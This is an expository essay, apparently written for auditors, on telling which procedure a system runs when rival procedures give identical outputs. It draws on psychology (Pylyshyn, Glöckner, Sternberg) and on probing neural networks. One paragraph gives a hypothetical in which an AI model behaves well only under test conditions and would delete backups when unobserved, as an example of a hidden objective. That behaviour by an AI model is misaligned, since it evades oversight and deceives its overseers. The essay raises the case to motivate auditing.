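# Telling which algorithm a model runs when rival algorithms give the same outputs

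## What it means for two procedures to give the same outputs

A procedure, or algorithm, is the sequence of internal steps a system uses to turn an input into an output. Different procedures can carry out any given task and give the same answers, so the answers alone don't show which procedure a person, a program or a neural network used. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they began to explain thinking as computation and found that several theories fitted the same behaviour. The same problem now arises with AI models. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks how a model behaves and whether it is safe, wants to predict what the model will do in untested situations, and knowing its procedure helps. Response times, mistakes and the pattern of easy and hard questions provide some evidence from outside the model. The rest comes from reading and altering its internal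 states.

### One function, two procedures

Two versions of Euclid's algorithm find the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly, and they give the same answer for every pair. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes to 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The version most people learn today divides and keeps the remainder. 48 divided by 18 leaves 12, 18 divided by 12 leaves 6, and 12 divided by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is again 6. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) use this pair of algorithms as an example in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*

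The function here is the pairing of inputs with answers, such as 48 and 18 with 6, or 50 and 15 with 5. Repeated subtraction and repeated division are two procedures for computing it. An implementation is a physical thing that carries out a procedure, such as a chip or a schoolchild with a pencil. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three similar levels, and Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes parallel schemes by several other theorists.

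In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn uses a desk calculator to show why different levels need different explanations. If the printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but takes the same time to add numbers of any size, the explanation has to describe its method. TheSame is true if it is unusually fast at finding the logarithm of 1, perhaps because its maker stored that answer in advance.

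### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. In *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, Dawson explains that strong equivalence also requires both systems to build the procedure out of the same basic operations, which psychologists call the architecture. Dawson illustrates the difference between weak and strong equivalence with ELIZA, a 1960s program that slotted pieces of the user's sentences into ready-made templates. It was hard to convince some users that they were not talking to a human. A test based only on the conversation cannot distinguish template-filling from understanding.

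Buller defines strong equivalence more exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures P and Q that always return the same answers are strongly equivalent if every intermediate state s in a run of P has exactly one counterpart f(s) in the run of Q, and if, whenever P goes from s to t, Q goes from f(s) to f(t). The subtraction and division versions of Euclid's algorithm fail this test on 48 and 18 because the subtraction run has more steps, so the steps of the two runs cannot be matched one to one.

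How could anyone establish strong equivalence without seeing the steps? Pylyshyn proposed three kinds of evidence, and Euclid's method can illustrate them all.

Relative complexity evidence is about which problems are harder for the system. The subtraction version takes 499 subtractions for 1,000 and 2, but five for 13 and 8. The division version takes one division for 1,000 and 2, but five for 13 and 8. The order of difficulty reverses, so a device that is far slower on 1,000 and 2 than on 13 and 8 is probably subtracting.

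Error evidence comes from the mistakes a system makes. Suppose the device gives up after a hundred steps. It will fail on 1,000 and 2 if it uses repeated subtraction, but not if it divides. Dawson reports from his work with Harshman that people who see letters very briefly mistake E for F more often than F for E. That asymmetry makes sense if the visual system collects strokes one at a time and sometimes misses one.

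Intermediate state evidence is evidence about what a system holds partway through a computation. Given 48 and 18, the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm passes through 30, which the division version never produces if division counts as a single step. For people, the classic source of this evidence is thinking aloud. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded someone solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. They drew the solution as a graph of 238 states of knowledge, extracted 14 rules from it and built a program out of the rules. The program accounted for about 80% of the graph, but because they had built it from the same person's record, the figure measures fit rather than prediction.

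All of this requires assumptions about the implementation. Buller argues that relative complexity evidence can decide between rival procedures only if a given computational state corresponds to the same type of physical state each time it occurs. In Euclid's algorithm, for example, if one subtraction took a microsecond and the next took a minute, 499 subtractions would not necessarily take longer than 5, so we could not infer the number of steps from the total time. Pylyshyn had already warned in *Computation and cognition* (1980) that theorists can adjust a computational model after the fact to fit almost any set of observations unless they validate the architecture and the algorithm independently.

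Simplicity does not settle which procedure a system runs either. Buller cites experiments in which people seemed to search a memorised list to the end even after passing the item they were looking for. If the brain does that, we cannot safely assume that it uses the simplest procedure, and there is no obvious reason to think the assumption is safer for a trained network.

### Four grades of identical outputs

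"The same outputs" can mean several things, and how much an outside observer can learn depends on which meaning applies. The table lists four meanings, each stricter than the one above it.

| What the two procedures share | What can no longer separate them | What still can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers on the inputs tested | Those answers | Answers to new inputs, including errors; confidence; response time; internal measurements |
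| Answers on all inputs | Any error or difference in accuracy | Confidence; response time; internal measurements |
| Full probabilities on all inputs | Confidence as well | Response time; internal measurements |
| Full probabilities and timing on all inputs | Response time as well | Internal measurements |

An example that Buller takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan shows how far apart the top two rows are. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. The rule "return the input" fits. So does the rule

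(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

because for each of those inputs one of the brackets is zero. On input 6 the two rules part: one gives 6, the other 126. An input like this, on which rival procedures lead to different measurements, is a diagnostic input. The trick generalises, since adding one bracket for every tested number produces a rival that passes any finite test and then goes its own way.

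Suppose, as Flanagan does, that the programmer unnecessarily wrote the last step of the rule as adding 2n − n instead of n. No input would reveal this, because both versions always give the same output. Flanagan thought both descriptions should probably count as good explanations of the computer. Buller disagrees, and seems right, because the descriptions are incompatible as hypotheses about the states the computer passes through, so at most one of them is true. Someone with access to the computer's memory could find out which.

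The row about probabilities matters because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the visible text comes from those probabilities. Two models may both answer "Paris" even though one gives it a probability of 99% and the other 60%, and an auditor who sees only the text misses this difference. If the models pick tokens at random according to these probabilities, the auditor needs many repeated draws even to establish that they give the same answer.

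An outsider could measure memory use as well as timing. Blass and colleagues describe two ways to feed the result of one calculation into another. A program can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes memory, or it can recompute each character every time the second calculation needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. Two programs could also run at the same speed but use different amounts of memory.

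In practice, an audit can nearly always test only some of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Exhaustive testing is feasible for toy tasks, such as adding two numbers below 100, which has only 10,000 possible questions, but not for a general-purpose model. The auditor therefore can't be sure that two procedures that have agreed so far will keep agreeing, but some of the untested inputs may show which one the model runs.

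### Differences that no outside test can find

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore determined whether a well-chosen series of inputs can always reveal an internal difference between machines of a simple kind. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and its output depends only on its current state. The experimenter can feed in any inputs and watch the outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

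Two machines each read a string of 0s and 1s. Machine A has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state at every 1 and ignores every 0. It outputs 0 in "even" and 1 in "odd". Machine B has four states, numbered 0 to 3. It starts at 0, moves up by one at every 1, going from 3 back to 0, and also ignores 0s. It outputs 0 in states 0 and 2, and 1 in states 1 and 3. Both machines therefore output whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, for every input, however long. B's state also shows whether an even count is a multiple of four, which A's state does not. B's outputs don't depend on this difference, so no test that uses only inputs and outputs can reveal it.

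Moore also worked out how much testing is needed to show that two machines always give the same outputs. In a machine with n states, any two states that give different outputs for some input sequence will do so for one of length n − 1 or less. A and B can be treated as a single machine with six states, so testing all 32 sequences of five inputs is enough. If A and B give the same outputs at every step of those sequences, they give the same outputs for every input sequence.

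However, the experimenter needs to know the maximum number of states the machine could have. Moore proved that without this limit, any finite experiment has results that other machines would also have produced, even though they would behave differently from the real one in some other experiment. For example, a third machine might imitate A for a thousand inputs and then reverse its outputs. A large neural network has so many possible internal states that such a limit gives no practical help.

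An auditor who looks inside machine B can learn more than its outputs reveal, but what they learn depends on the method. Reading the machine's state would show the count modulo four. Manually switching it from state 0 to state 2 would change no current or later output, because the outputs don't depend on the extra information. That information could matter if an engineer added a second output that used it.

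### How much detail counts as the same algorithm

Blass and colleagues argue that no precise definition will capture what people mean by "the same procedure". Most mathematicians call both versions of Euclid's method "the Euclidean algorithm", even though one subtracts several times where the other divides once. On a very simple computer that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. It is important to someone who needs an answer quickly or has hardware that cannot divide, but much less so to a mathematician who wants to extend the idea to polynomials.

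A series of small changes can also turn one algorithm into another. Blass sorts exam papers by making small stacks, putting each stack in order by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. With 64 papers in stacks of one, this is mergesort. With a single stack of 64, it is insertion sort, which computer scientists regard as a different algorithm. The stacks can also hold 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 papers, and a reasonable person could say that any two neighbouring sizes give the same method with a different setting.

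Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, uses Euclid's algorithm to argue that algorithms are partial descriptions, some more detailed than others, and that one program can satisfy several at once. Every program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the division version, since repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder. The reverse is not true, because a program may find the remainder another way.

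"Does this network subtract or divide?" may therefore have the answer "both". Whether two procedures are equivalent depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, as reflected in the title of Gurevich and Huggins (1998), *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Once an auditor fixes that level, the question has a definite answer. For example, the auditor can ask whether the system ever forms the number 30 while computing 6 from 48 and 18.

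### What there is to measure inside a network

A neural network converts its input into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Unlike activations, the network's weights are set during training and then stay the same for every input.

At the far end the network produces a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities p:

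p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so two networks with identical probabilities can have different logits. Similarly, swapping two units within a layer, together with the weights leading into and out of them, changes the order of the activations but not what the network computes. Few people would call the result a new procedure, so comparing two networks number by number is too fine a test.

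A probe is a small model that an investigator trains to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a network has learned to compute greatest common divisors. The investigator could run it on many pairs of numbers, record the activations of one layer, and train a probe to recover the first difference, which is 30 for 48 and 18. Success would be consistent with the network using the subtraction procedure but would not prove it, because the probe itself may be computing the difference from information about the two inputs in the activations.

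Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests whether the network uses the quantity. The investigator replaces activations in one run with the corresponding activations from another and observes the output. On 50 and 15, the first difference is 35 and the answer is 5. The investigator replaces the activations that seem to carry the 35 with the corresponding ones from the run on 48 and 18, where the first difference is 30. If the network is subtracting, it should continue from 30 and 15 and return 15. If the answer stays at 5, either the network does not work that way or the investigator has patched the wrong place.

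Auditors usually care about goal-relevant computation, which is internal processing that represents outcomes, plans towards them or scores actions by them. Suppose an AI assistant refuses, in every test, to delete a company's backup files. It may have acquired a fixed habit of refusing such requests. Or it may represent what would follow from each action, including whether anyone would notice, and refuse because refusing scores best under the test conditions. Both explanations fit the same test record, but they give an auditor quite different reasons to expect a refusal when deletion would help with the task and nobody is watching. In the second case, the assistant could have a hidden objective that the record does not reveal. Scoring actions by their outcomes is not in itself cause for concern, since any chess program does it. The auditor needs to know which outcomes the model represents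 and whether those representations affect what it does.

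## How psychologists tell apart strategies that make the same choices

In a typical decision experiment, a person has to choose the better of two stocks, A and B. Four experts have each predicted whether each stock will do well (+) or badly (−). The person also sees how often each expert has been right, say 80, 70, 60 and 55 times out of 100. Psychologists call the experts cues and their success rates validities. They want to know the person's strategy, the procedure that leads from the eight signs to a choice. This is difficult because quite different strategies often lead to the same stock.

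### The four strategies

Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, compares four strategies, plus random guessing.

A person using take-the-best looks at the most reliable expert first. If that expert rates one stock + and the other −, the person picks the stock rated + and ignores the other experts. If the expert rates both stocks the same, the person moves to the next most reliable expert. A person using equal weights counts the plus signs for each stock, picks the stock with more, and guesses if there is a tie. A person using weighted adding gives each expert a weight, such as validity minus 0.5, adds up the weights of the experts who favour each stock, and picks the stock with the higher total.

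Parallel constraint satisfaction models partly automatic, intuitive decisions as a small network with one node for each expert and each stock. Every node has an activation between −1 and 1. An expert's node raises the activation of stocks the expert rates + and lowers the activation of those rated −, while the two stock nodes suppress each other. Activation also flows back from the stocks to the experts, so once stock A is slightly ahead, the experts who favour A gain influence and the others lose it.

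Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, give the rule for updating the nodes. Suppose a node has activation a and receives input s, which is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the strength of the link. Its next activation is

0.9a + s(1 − a) if s is zero or positive,

0.9a + s(a + 1) if s is negative.

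All the nodes update together in repeated rounds until their activations stop changing. The stock with the higher activation is the model's choice, and the number of rounds is its prediction of how long the decision takes.

Weighted adding can make exactly the same choices as take-the-best. Suppose the experts have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the best expert favours stock A and the other three favour stock B, A wins by 8 to 7. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones put together, so the best expert who prefers one stock always decides the outcome, as in take-the-best. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two strategies can make different choices, because the three weaker experts can outvote the best one by 6 to 4. If all the weights are the same, weighted adding makes the same choices as the equal-weights strategy.

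### What choices alone can show

Bröder and Schiffer proposed calculating how likely a person's choices would be under each strategy. They showed in 2003 that the more obvious approach, counting how many choices fit each strategy, gives biased results when a strategy calls for guessing on some tasks, as equal weights does after a tie.

Their method assumes that the person sticks to one strategy but slips at a constant rate, ε. If the experiment has n_j tasks of type j, and m_j of the person's choices on them fit the strategy, the likelihood is

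L = Π_j C(n_j, m_j) × (1 − ε)^m_j × ε^(n_j − m_j),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m things out of n, and Π_j means multiplying over all the task types. The best estimate of ε is the share of choices that don't fit. Where the strategy calls for a guess, ε is 0.5. The researcher assigns the person to the strategy with the highest L.

In Glöckner's worked example, six of a person's ten choices fit take-the-best and eight fit equal weights, so the estimated error rates are 0.4 and 0.2. The probability of exactly six fitting choices under take-the-best is 210 × 0.6^6 × 0.4^4, or about 0.25. The probability of exactly eight under equal weights is 45 × 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.30, so equal weights explains the choices better.

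The example understates how much better equal weights fits the choices than take-the-best does. The factors 210 and 45 count all the ways in which six or eight choices out of ten could fit a strategy, but the researcher knows which choices did fit. The probability of the actual sequence of choices is about 0.0012 under take-the-best and 0.0067 under equal weights, a ratio of more than five to one. The full method avoids this problem by grouping the tasks so that each strategy makes the same prediction for every task of a type. The counting factor is then the same for all the strategies and cancels out.

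In Bröder and Schiffer's simulations, the method misclassified fewer than 20% of cases at error rates of up to 25%, as long as the strategies predicted different choices. It can't distinguish strategies that predict the same choices. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, take-the-best and weighted adding make the same predictions, so someone whose choices fit one nine times out of ten fits the other equally often. The likelihood is .39 for both, and the two would remain equal even after a thousand more choices.

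Glöckner concludes that the counts of take-the-best and equal-weights users in earlier studies that relied on choices are only upper limits, because weighted adding with suitable weights can produce the same choices as either of these simple strategies.

### Adding decision time and confidence

Glöckner measured how long people took and how confident they were, as well as what they chose, and scored all three measures together. Each strategy then has to predict which tasks will be slow and which will leave people unsure. The table shows the predicted choices and relative decision times for three of his six task types, with cue validities of 80%, 70%, 60% and 55%. Higher time values mean slower decisions.

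| Strategy | Experts 1–3 favour A, expert 4 favours B | Expert 1 favours A, experts 2–4 favour B | Experts 1 and 2 see no difference, 3 favours A, 4 favours B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | A, −0.167 | A, −0.167 | A, 0.833 |
| Equal weights | A, 0 | B, 0 | guess, 0 |
| Weighted adding | A, 0 | B, 0 | A, 0 |
| Parallel constraint satisfaction | A, −0.400 | B, 0.600 | A, 0.130 |

The numbers are contrast weights, which describe the pattern of fast and slow tasks but not the times in seconds. Someone using take-the-best needs one expert on five of the six task types and three on the sixth. Subtracting the average, 1⅓, from each count and dividing by the range, 2, gives −0.167 five times and 0.833 once. Contrast weights always add up to zero. They span a range of 1 except for equal weights and weighted adding, where they are all zero because the person does the same sums every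 time. Parallel constraint satisfaction is slowest when the best expert disagrees with the other three, because the network then takes longest to settle.

Each strategy also predicts how confident people will be in their choices. For take-the-best, confidence depends on the validity of the expert who determined the choice. For the two adding strategies, it depends on the gap between the totals, and for parallel constraint satisfaction, on the gap between the final activations.

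The next step is to compare the predictions with the data. Decision times are usually skewed by a few very slow answers, so Glöckner takes their logarithms. He assumes that the log time x_i on trial i comes from a normal distribution with mean μ + t_i R and standard deviation σ, where t_i is the contrast weight. R stretches the predicted pattern to fit the person's actual differences in speed, and it can't be negative. The likelihood of a single time is

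(1 / √(2πσ²)) × exp(−(x_i − μ − t_i R)² / (2σ²)).

Confidence ratings get a term of the same form, with their own μ, R and σ. The total likelihood is the product of the binomial term for choices and the terms for all the times and ratings. Statistical software finds the parameter values that maximize it.

Strategies with more adjustable parameters have an unfair advantage, since they can bend further towards the data. Take-the-best and parallel constraint satisfaction have seven: ε, and μ, σ and R for each of the other two measures. Equal weights and weighted adding have six, because they predict no differences in time and so don't need an R for it. Random guessing has four. Glöckner corrects for this with the Bayesian information criterion,

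BIC = −2 ln L + N_p ln N_obs,

where N_p is the number of parameters and N_obs the number of observations. The person goes to the strategy with the lowest BIC.

How one counts observations affects the comparison. Sixty tasks with three measures each give 180 observations, but repeated answers to one type of task are similar, so Glöckner also tried counting 18, one for each measure on each of six task types, which worked better. With 18 observations, parallel constraint satisfaction beats weighted adding if it makes the data more than √18, or about 4.2, times as likely; with 180, the factor must exceed √180, or about 13.4.

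### How well the method recovers known strategies

Nobody knows for certain which strategy a real person used, so Glöckner tested the method on simulated people. He generated choices, times and ratings from each of the five strategies (including guessing), with error rates from 5% to 25% and four levels of noise in the times and ratings. The noise levels correspond to maximum effect sizes of 1.25, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, where 1 means that the average times for the fastest and slowest types of task are one standard deviation apart. He simulated 100 people for every combination, 10,000 in all.

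The method identified users of take-the-best and equal weights almost perfectly, and did very well on weighted adding. Simulated users of parallel constraint satisfaction were harder to identify. The results were acceptable for effect sizes of 1 or more, but below that the method misclassified most of these users, mainly as weighted adders. Doubling the number of tasks to 120 made the results satisfactory at an effect size of 0.75, but there were still many mistakes at 0.5.

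These mistakes go in one direction because weighted adding predicts the same decision time for every type of task, and noisy data look much like data with no difference. The two strategies make the same choices, and their contrast weights for confidence never differ by more than 0.05, so separating them depends almost entirely on decision time. A result of "weighted adding" may therefore mean only that the timing data were too noisy to show a difference between task types.

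Time and confidence also helped when choices alone could partly distinguish the strategies. At an error rate of 25%, the method based on choices correctly identified 79% of simulated equal-weights users and 61% of random guessers. Using all three measures raised these figures to 94% and 83%. Many of the remaining guessers were mistaken for equal-weights users, which is unsurprising because equal-weights users also guess on four of the six task types.

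Glöckner generated the simulated data to meet all of the method's assumptions. His results therefore show how well the method works when a person uses one of the listed strategies and their responses contain noise of the assumed form.

### Choosing tasks on which the strategies differ

A badly chosen set of tasks can make a poor theory look good. In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig introduced the priority heuristic, a simple rule for choosing between gambles, and reported that it predicted people's choices well. But on 89% of their tasks it predicted the same choice as an established rival, cumulative prospect theory. It performed much worse when other researchers used more tasks on which the two theories disagreed.

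Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, offer a systematic way to find diagnostic inputs. Four experts and two stocks allow 240 patterns of plus and minus signs in which the stocks differ. Swapping the names of the stocks makes no real difference, and nor does it matter whether an expert rates both stocks + or both −, so 40 patterns remain. For each one, the researcher works out what every strategy predicts for choice, time and confidence, and puts the times and confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Each strategy is then a point in a three-dimensional space, and the distance between two strategies is

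√(difference in choice² + difference in time² + difference in confidence²).

The researcher rescales the distances for each pair of strategies so that no pair dominates, averages them over all the pairs, and picks the patterns with the highest averages. Because a high average can hide a pair that none of the chosen patterns separates, the researcher then checks every pair and swaps in another pattern if needed.

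Jekel and colleagues tested this on 544,320 simulated people, with the same five strategies. The table shows how often the classification was correct.

| Measures used | Most diagnostic tasks | Random tasks | Least diagnostic tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices | 76.1% | 41.6% | 18.4% |
| Choices and time | 93.4% | 80.5% | 35.5% |
| Choices, time and confidence | 92.9% | 89.3% | 80.7% |

Choices on the least diagnostic tasks identified people's strategies no better than picking one of the five at random, which would be right 20% of the time. Good tasks and extra measures can partly substitute for each other. With all three measures, random tasks did almost as well as the best ones. One reason to prefer a random or representative set is that people may adapt their strategy to the tasks they get, so unusual tasks may give a misleading picture of what they normally do.

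### Fast and slow decisions

Many psychologists believe that people have two distinct ways of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. If so, telling people to think carefully should shift them towards step-by-step strategies. Forst and Glöckner tested this with 128 people, each of whom made 60 different choices between stocks. They told 67 to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to reflect and take their time.

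The instructions clearly had an effect. The deliberate group averaged 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group, and picked the statistically better stock 91% of the time rather than 87%. Yet the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, parallel constraint satisfaction best described 59% of people, weighted adding 28%, and the two simpler strategies 13%. Choices alone would have done little to distinguish the strategies, since every strategy agreed with more than 80% of them. Decision times were more informative, because people decided faster when the experts' predictions fitted together well, which weighted adding does not predict when the number of experts stays the same.

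The study detected no shift, but it could have missed a modest one. Forst and Glöckner planned it to detect a medium-sized difference between the groups, with a value of 0.30 on a measure called Cramér's V, and the difference they observed was 0.20. The labels for individual people were also unstable. As a check, Forst and Glöckner fitted the adjustable version of parallel constraint satisfaction to 50 of each person's choices and tested the strategies on the remaining ten, repeating this until every choice had served as a test. Only 70 of the 128 people kept the same label. Twenty of the changes were between two versions of parallel constraint satisfaction, but only 12 of the 36 people first labelled as weighted adders kept that label. The check strengthened the finding that parallel constraint satisfaction describes most people, but a claim about any particular person would be much less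 safe.

### When people switch strategies

All these classifications assume that a person uses the same strategy throughout. Research on children's arithmetic shows that this assumption can be badly misleading. For about 15 years, psychologists widely accepted that six- and seven-year-olds add by counting up from the larger number, which is called the min strategy. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If children add this way, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Studies in Europe and North America found this pattern, even for individual children.

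Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, nevertheless calls the model wrong. In an experiment published the year before, he timed children's answers and asked them after each problem how they had solved it. The average times followed the usual straight line, but the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies in all, including recalling the answer from memory, and most children used at least three. When Siegler separated the trials by reported strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variation in times on trials where children said they had used the min strategy, and always less than 40% on the others.

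An invented example shows how averaging can mislead. Suppose a child takes two seconds to recall an answer, whatever the numbers, and two seconds plus one for each count when counting instead. If the child counts on a third of trials, the average time is 2 + m/3 seconds, where m is the smaller number. This average rises in a straight line with m, so a researcher who looks only at averages would conclude that the child always counts, taking a third of a second per count.

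People's reports of their own strategies can also be wrong. Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins later followed four- and five-year-olds as they discovered the min strategy. Some said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. Tasks can also change the strategy a researcher is trying to measure. Problems like 24 + 3 are very hard to solve by counting from one but easy with the min strategy. After the children met such problems, their use of the min strategy rose within two sessions from 15% to 65% of the trials on which they counted, and it stayed high when the ordinary problems returned.

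Choices alone can sometimes show that a person is using a mixture of strategies. Someone who uses a single strategy with a 20% error rate should stray from it about equally often on every type of task, while someone who switches between two strategies without making mistakes should vary only on tasks where the strategies disagree. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, compared these explanations using data from a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. Tversky had tested whether people's preferences can run in a circle, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A mixture of non-circular strategies best explained the choices of six of his eight participants, and a circular strategy with errors fitted the other two.

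For this comparison, Davis-Stober and Brown divided each model's best likelihood for the actual data by the sum of its best likelihoods for every possible set of data. This penalises models that could have explained almost anything. BIC was unsuitable because it penalises models with the same number of parameters equally. A model that allows up to 3% errors and one that allows up to 20% each have one parameter, although the second can fit many more results. Their method needs tasks on which the strategies predict different choices, so it cannot detect someone alternating between take-the-best and weighted adding with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which always predict the same choice.

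### The assumptions, in people and in networks

One of the listed strategies will always have the lowest BIC, even if the person used none of them. Glöckner recommends always including random guessing among the candidates, and suggests not assigning a strategy to anyone whose best match has an error rate of 30% or more. Forst and Glöckner also checked each person's best strategy against a model flexible enough to fit the choices as closely as possible, and found no significant misfit. But that check covered only choices, the measure on which rival strategies most often agree. They acknowledge leaving out evidence accumulation models, in which people gather evidence until it passes a threshold.

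A complete list of strategies would be even harder to draw up for a neural network. The four strategies come from ideas about how people think, but a trained network is not limited to those strategies. In the stock task, for example, a network could memorise the right answer to each of the 40 patterns. Psychologists would not consider this for someone who has just met the task, but it is a serious possibility for a network.

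The method also assumes that choices, times and confidence are independent once the strategy's predictions are accounted for. People tend to be less confident in slower decisions, but Glöckner points out that the strategies themselves predict much of this link. Take-the-best, for instance, predicts a perfect negative correlation between time and confidence across his six task types. The assumption could still fail, because a moment's distraction might make someone both slower and less sure. Glöckner's simulations did not include shared noise of that kind.

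For a network, the assumption fails if the auditor measures confidence by the probability of an answer, because the choice and the probability come from the same logits. If the network always gives its most probable answer, the probabilities determine the choice, and multiplying the two terms counts the same evidence twice. It would be better to drop the term for choices and compare each strategy's predictions with the probabilities directly. Decision time may not be available as a third measure, because many networks do the same amount of computation for every answer of a given length.

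The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful even for people, who presumably make more errors when the evidence is nearly balanced. Heck (2017), a conference poster, compared 104 people's choices with a list of strategies that included both the standard version of weighted adding and a probabilistic one, in which errors can become rarer as the evidence becomes more one-sided. By one statistical criterion, 46% of people fitted the standard version and 32% the probabilistic one, but by another these figures were reversed. It was evidently easier to identify people's strategy than the pattern of their errors.

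A network that picks between two answers at random according to their probabilities will not have a constant error rate. If the logits differ by 4, it picks the less likely answer about 2% of the time, and if they differ by 0.5, about 38% of the time. The probabilistic version of parallel constraint satisfaction uses the same formula, with activations multiplied by a fitted constant in place of logits, so it would be a more natural starting point than a constant error rate. If the network always gives its most probable answer, it makes no random slips and will normally answer a repeated question the same way every time. Ten repetitions then provide no more evidence than one, so the auditor should use many different tasks instead, as Forst and Glöckner did.

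The assumption that earlier tasks don't affect later ones holds better for networks than for people. People speed up with practice, so psychologists have to shuffle the tasks and correct the times for task order. A network with fixed weights does not learn or tire between separate runs. As long as earlier questions are not part of its input, an auditor can give it thousands of diagnostic tasks without changing its procedure the way 24 + 3 changed the children's.

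## Response time and amount of computation as evidence

Glöckner used decision times to help separate strategies that predict the same choices. The psychologist Saul Sternberg had used response times similarly in the 1960s to study how people search their memory. His experiment became a standard example of inferring a procedure from response times, and later of how easily that inference can be wrong.

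### Searching a memorised list

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed eight people a series of one to six digits, waited two seconds, and then showed them a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They were wrong on 1.3% of trials, so their answers gave almost no evidence of how they searched.

Suppose people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time. Each comparison takes c milliseconds on average, and everything else, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand, takes b. With s digits in memory, a "no" answer needs s comparisons and takes

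b + cs.

The time for a "yes" depends on when the search stops. An exhaustive search always runs to the end of the list, so a "yes" also takes b + cs. A self-terminating search stops at the match, which is equally likely to be in any position. It needs (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average and takes

b + c(s + 1)/2.

If the search is self-terminating, then, each extra digit should add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no".

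The average time was about 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit, and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. For lists of two to six digits, the slopes for "yes" and "no" differed by only 3 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3. A self-terminating search would have produced a difference of around 20 milliseconds per digit. Six other people, who kept the same list for many trials in a row, also had a slope of 38.

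Sternberg concluded that people search serially, meaning one item at a time, and exhaustively, meaning to the end of the list even after a match, at 25 to 30 digits a second. He pointed out that if it takes a while to check whether a match has occurred, one check at the end may be quicker than a check after every comparison.

He also considered a parallel search, in which all the comparisons start together and the person answers "no" when the slowest one ends. Times would rise with the length of the list here too, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But if the comparisons are independent, and each is as fast as it would be alone, there is a limit to how steep the rise can be. If each takes an exponentially distributed time with mean m, for example, the slowest of s takes

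m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)

on average, which is only 2.45m for six digits, compared with 6m for a serial search. Sternberg's "no" times rose more steeply than any parallel search of this kind allows.

### A parallel search with the same times

That limit does not apply if comparisons slow each other down. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) recounts that several researchers, including himself, realised around 1970 that a parallel search with limited capacity can also produce a straight line.

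In the simplest example, the two kinds of search have exactly the same completion times. Suppose each comparison in a serial search takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 38 milliseconds, so its rate is v = 1/38 per millisecond. An unfinished comparison then has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond, however long it has been running.

Now suppose that a parallel search has the same total capacity, v, and divides it equally among the unfinished comparisons. With three digits in memory, each comparison runs at v/3. Completions therefore occur at a total rate of 3 × v/3 = v, so the first takes 38 milliseconds on average. The two remaining comparisons then run at v/2 each, so the next completion also takes 38 milliseconds on average. The last comparison runs at v and takes another 38 on average. At every stage the waiting time has the same distribution as in the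 serial search, so the total does too. Response times alone therefore cannot show which of the two searches a person is using, however many are collected.

If the search is exhaustive, the times don't even have to be exponential. The total work is the same whether the comparisons run one at a time or in parallel, so as long as the full capacity is in use, the last one finishes at the same moment.

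Sternberg's conclusion about when the search stops has a similar weakness. If every comparison takes exactly the same amount of work, a search that divides its capacity equally among the comparisons finishes them all at once. Stopping at the match then saves no time, so the slopes for "yes" and "no" are equal even though the search is self-terminating. Townsend finds models with no variation in step times unrealistic, but a model with a little variation would give nearly the same result. This also weakens Buller's argument that we can't assume the brain uses the simplest procedure, since Buller used Sternberg's exhaustive search as evidence.

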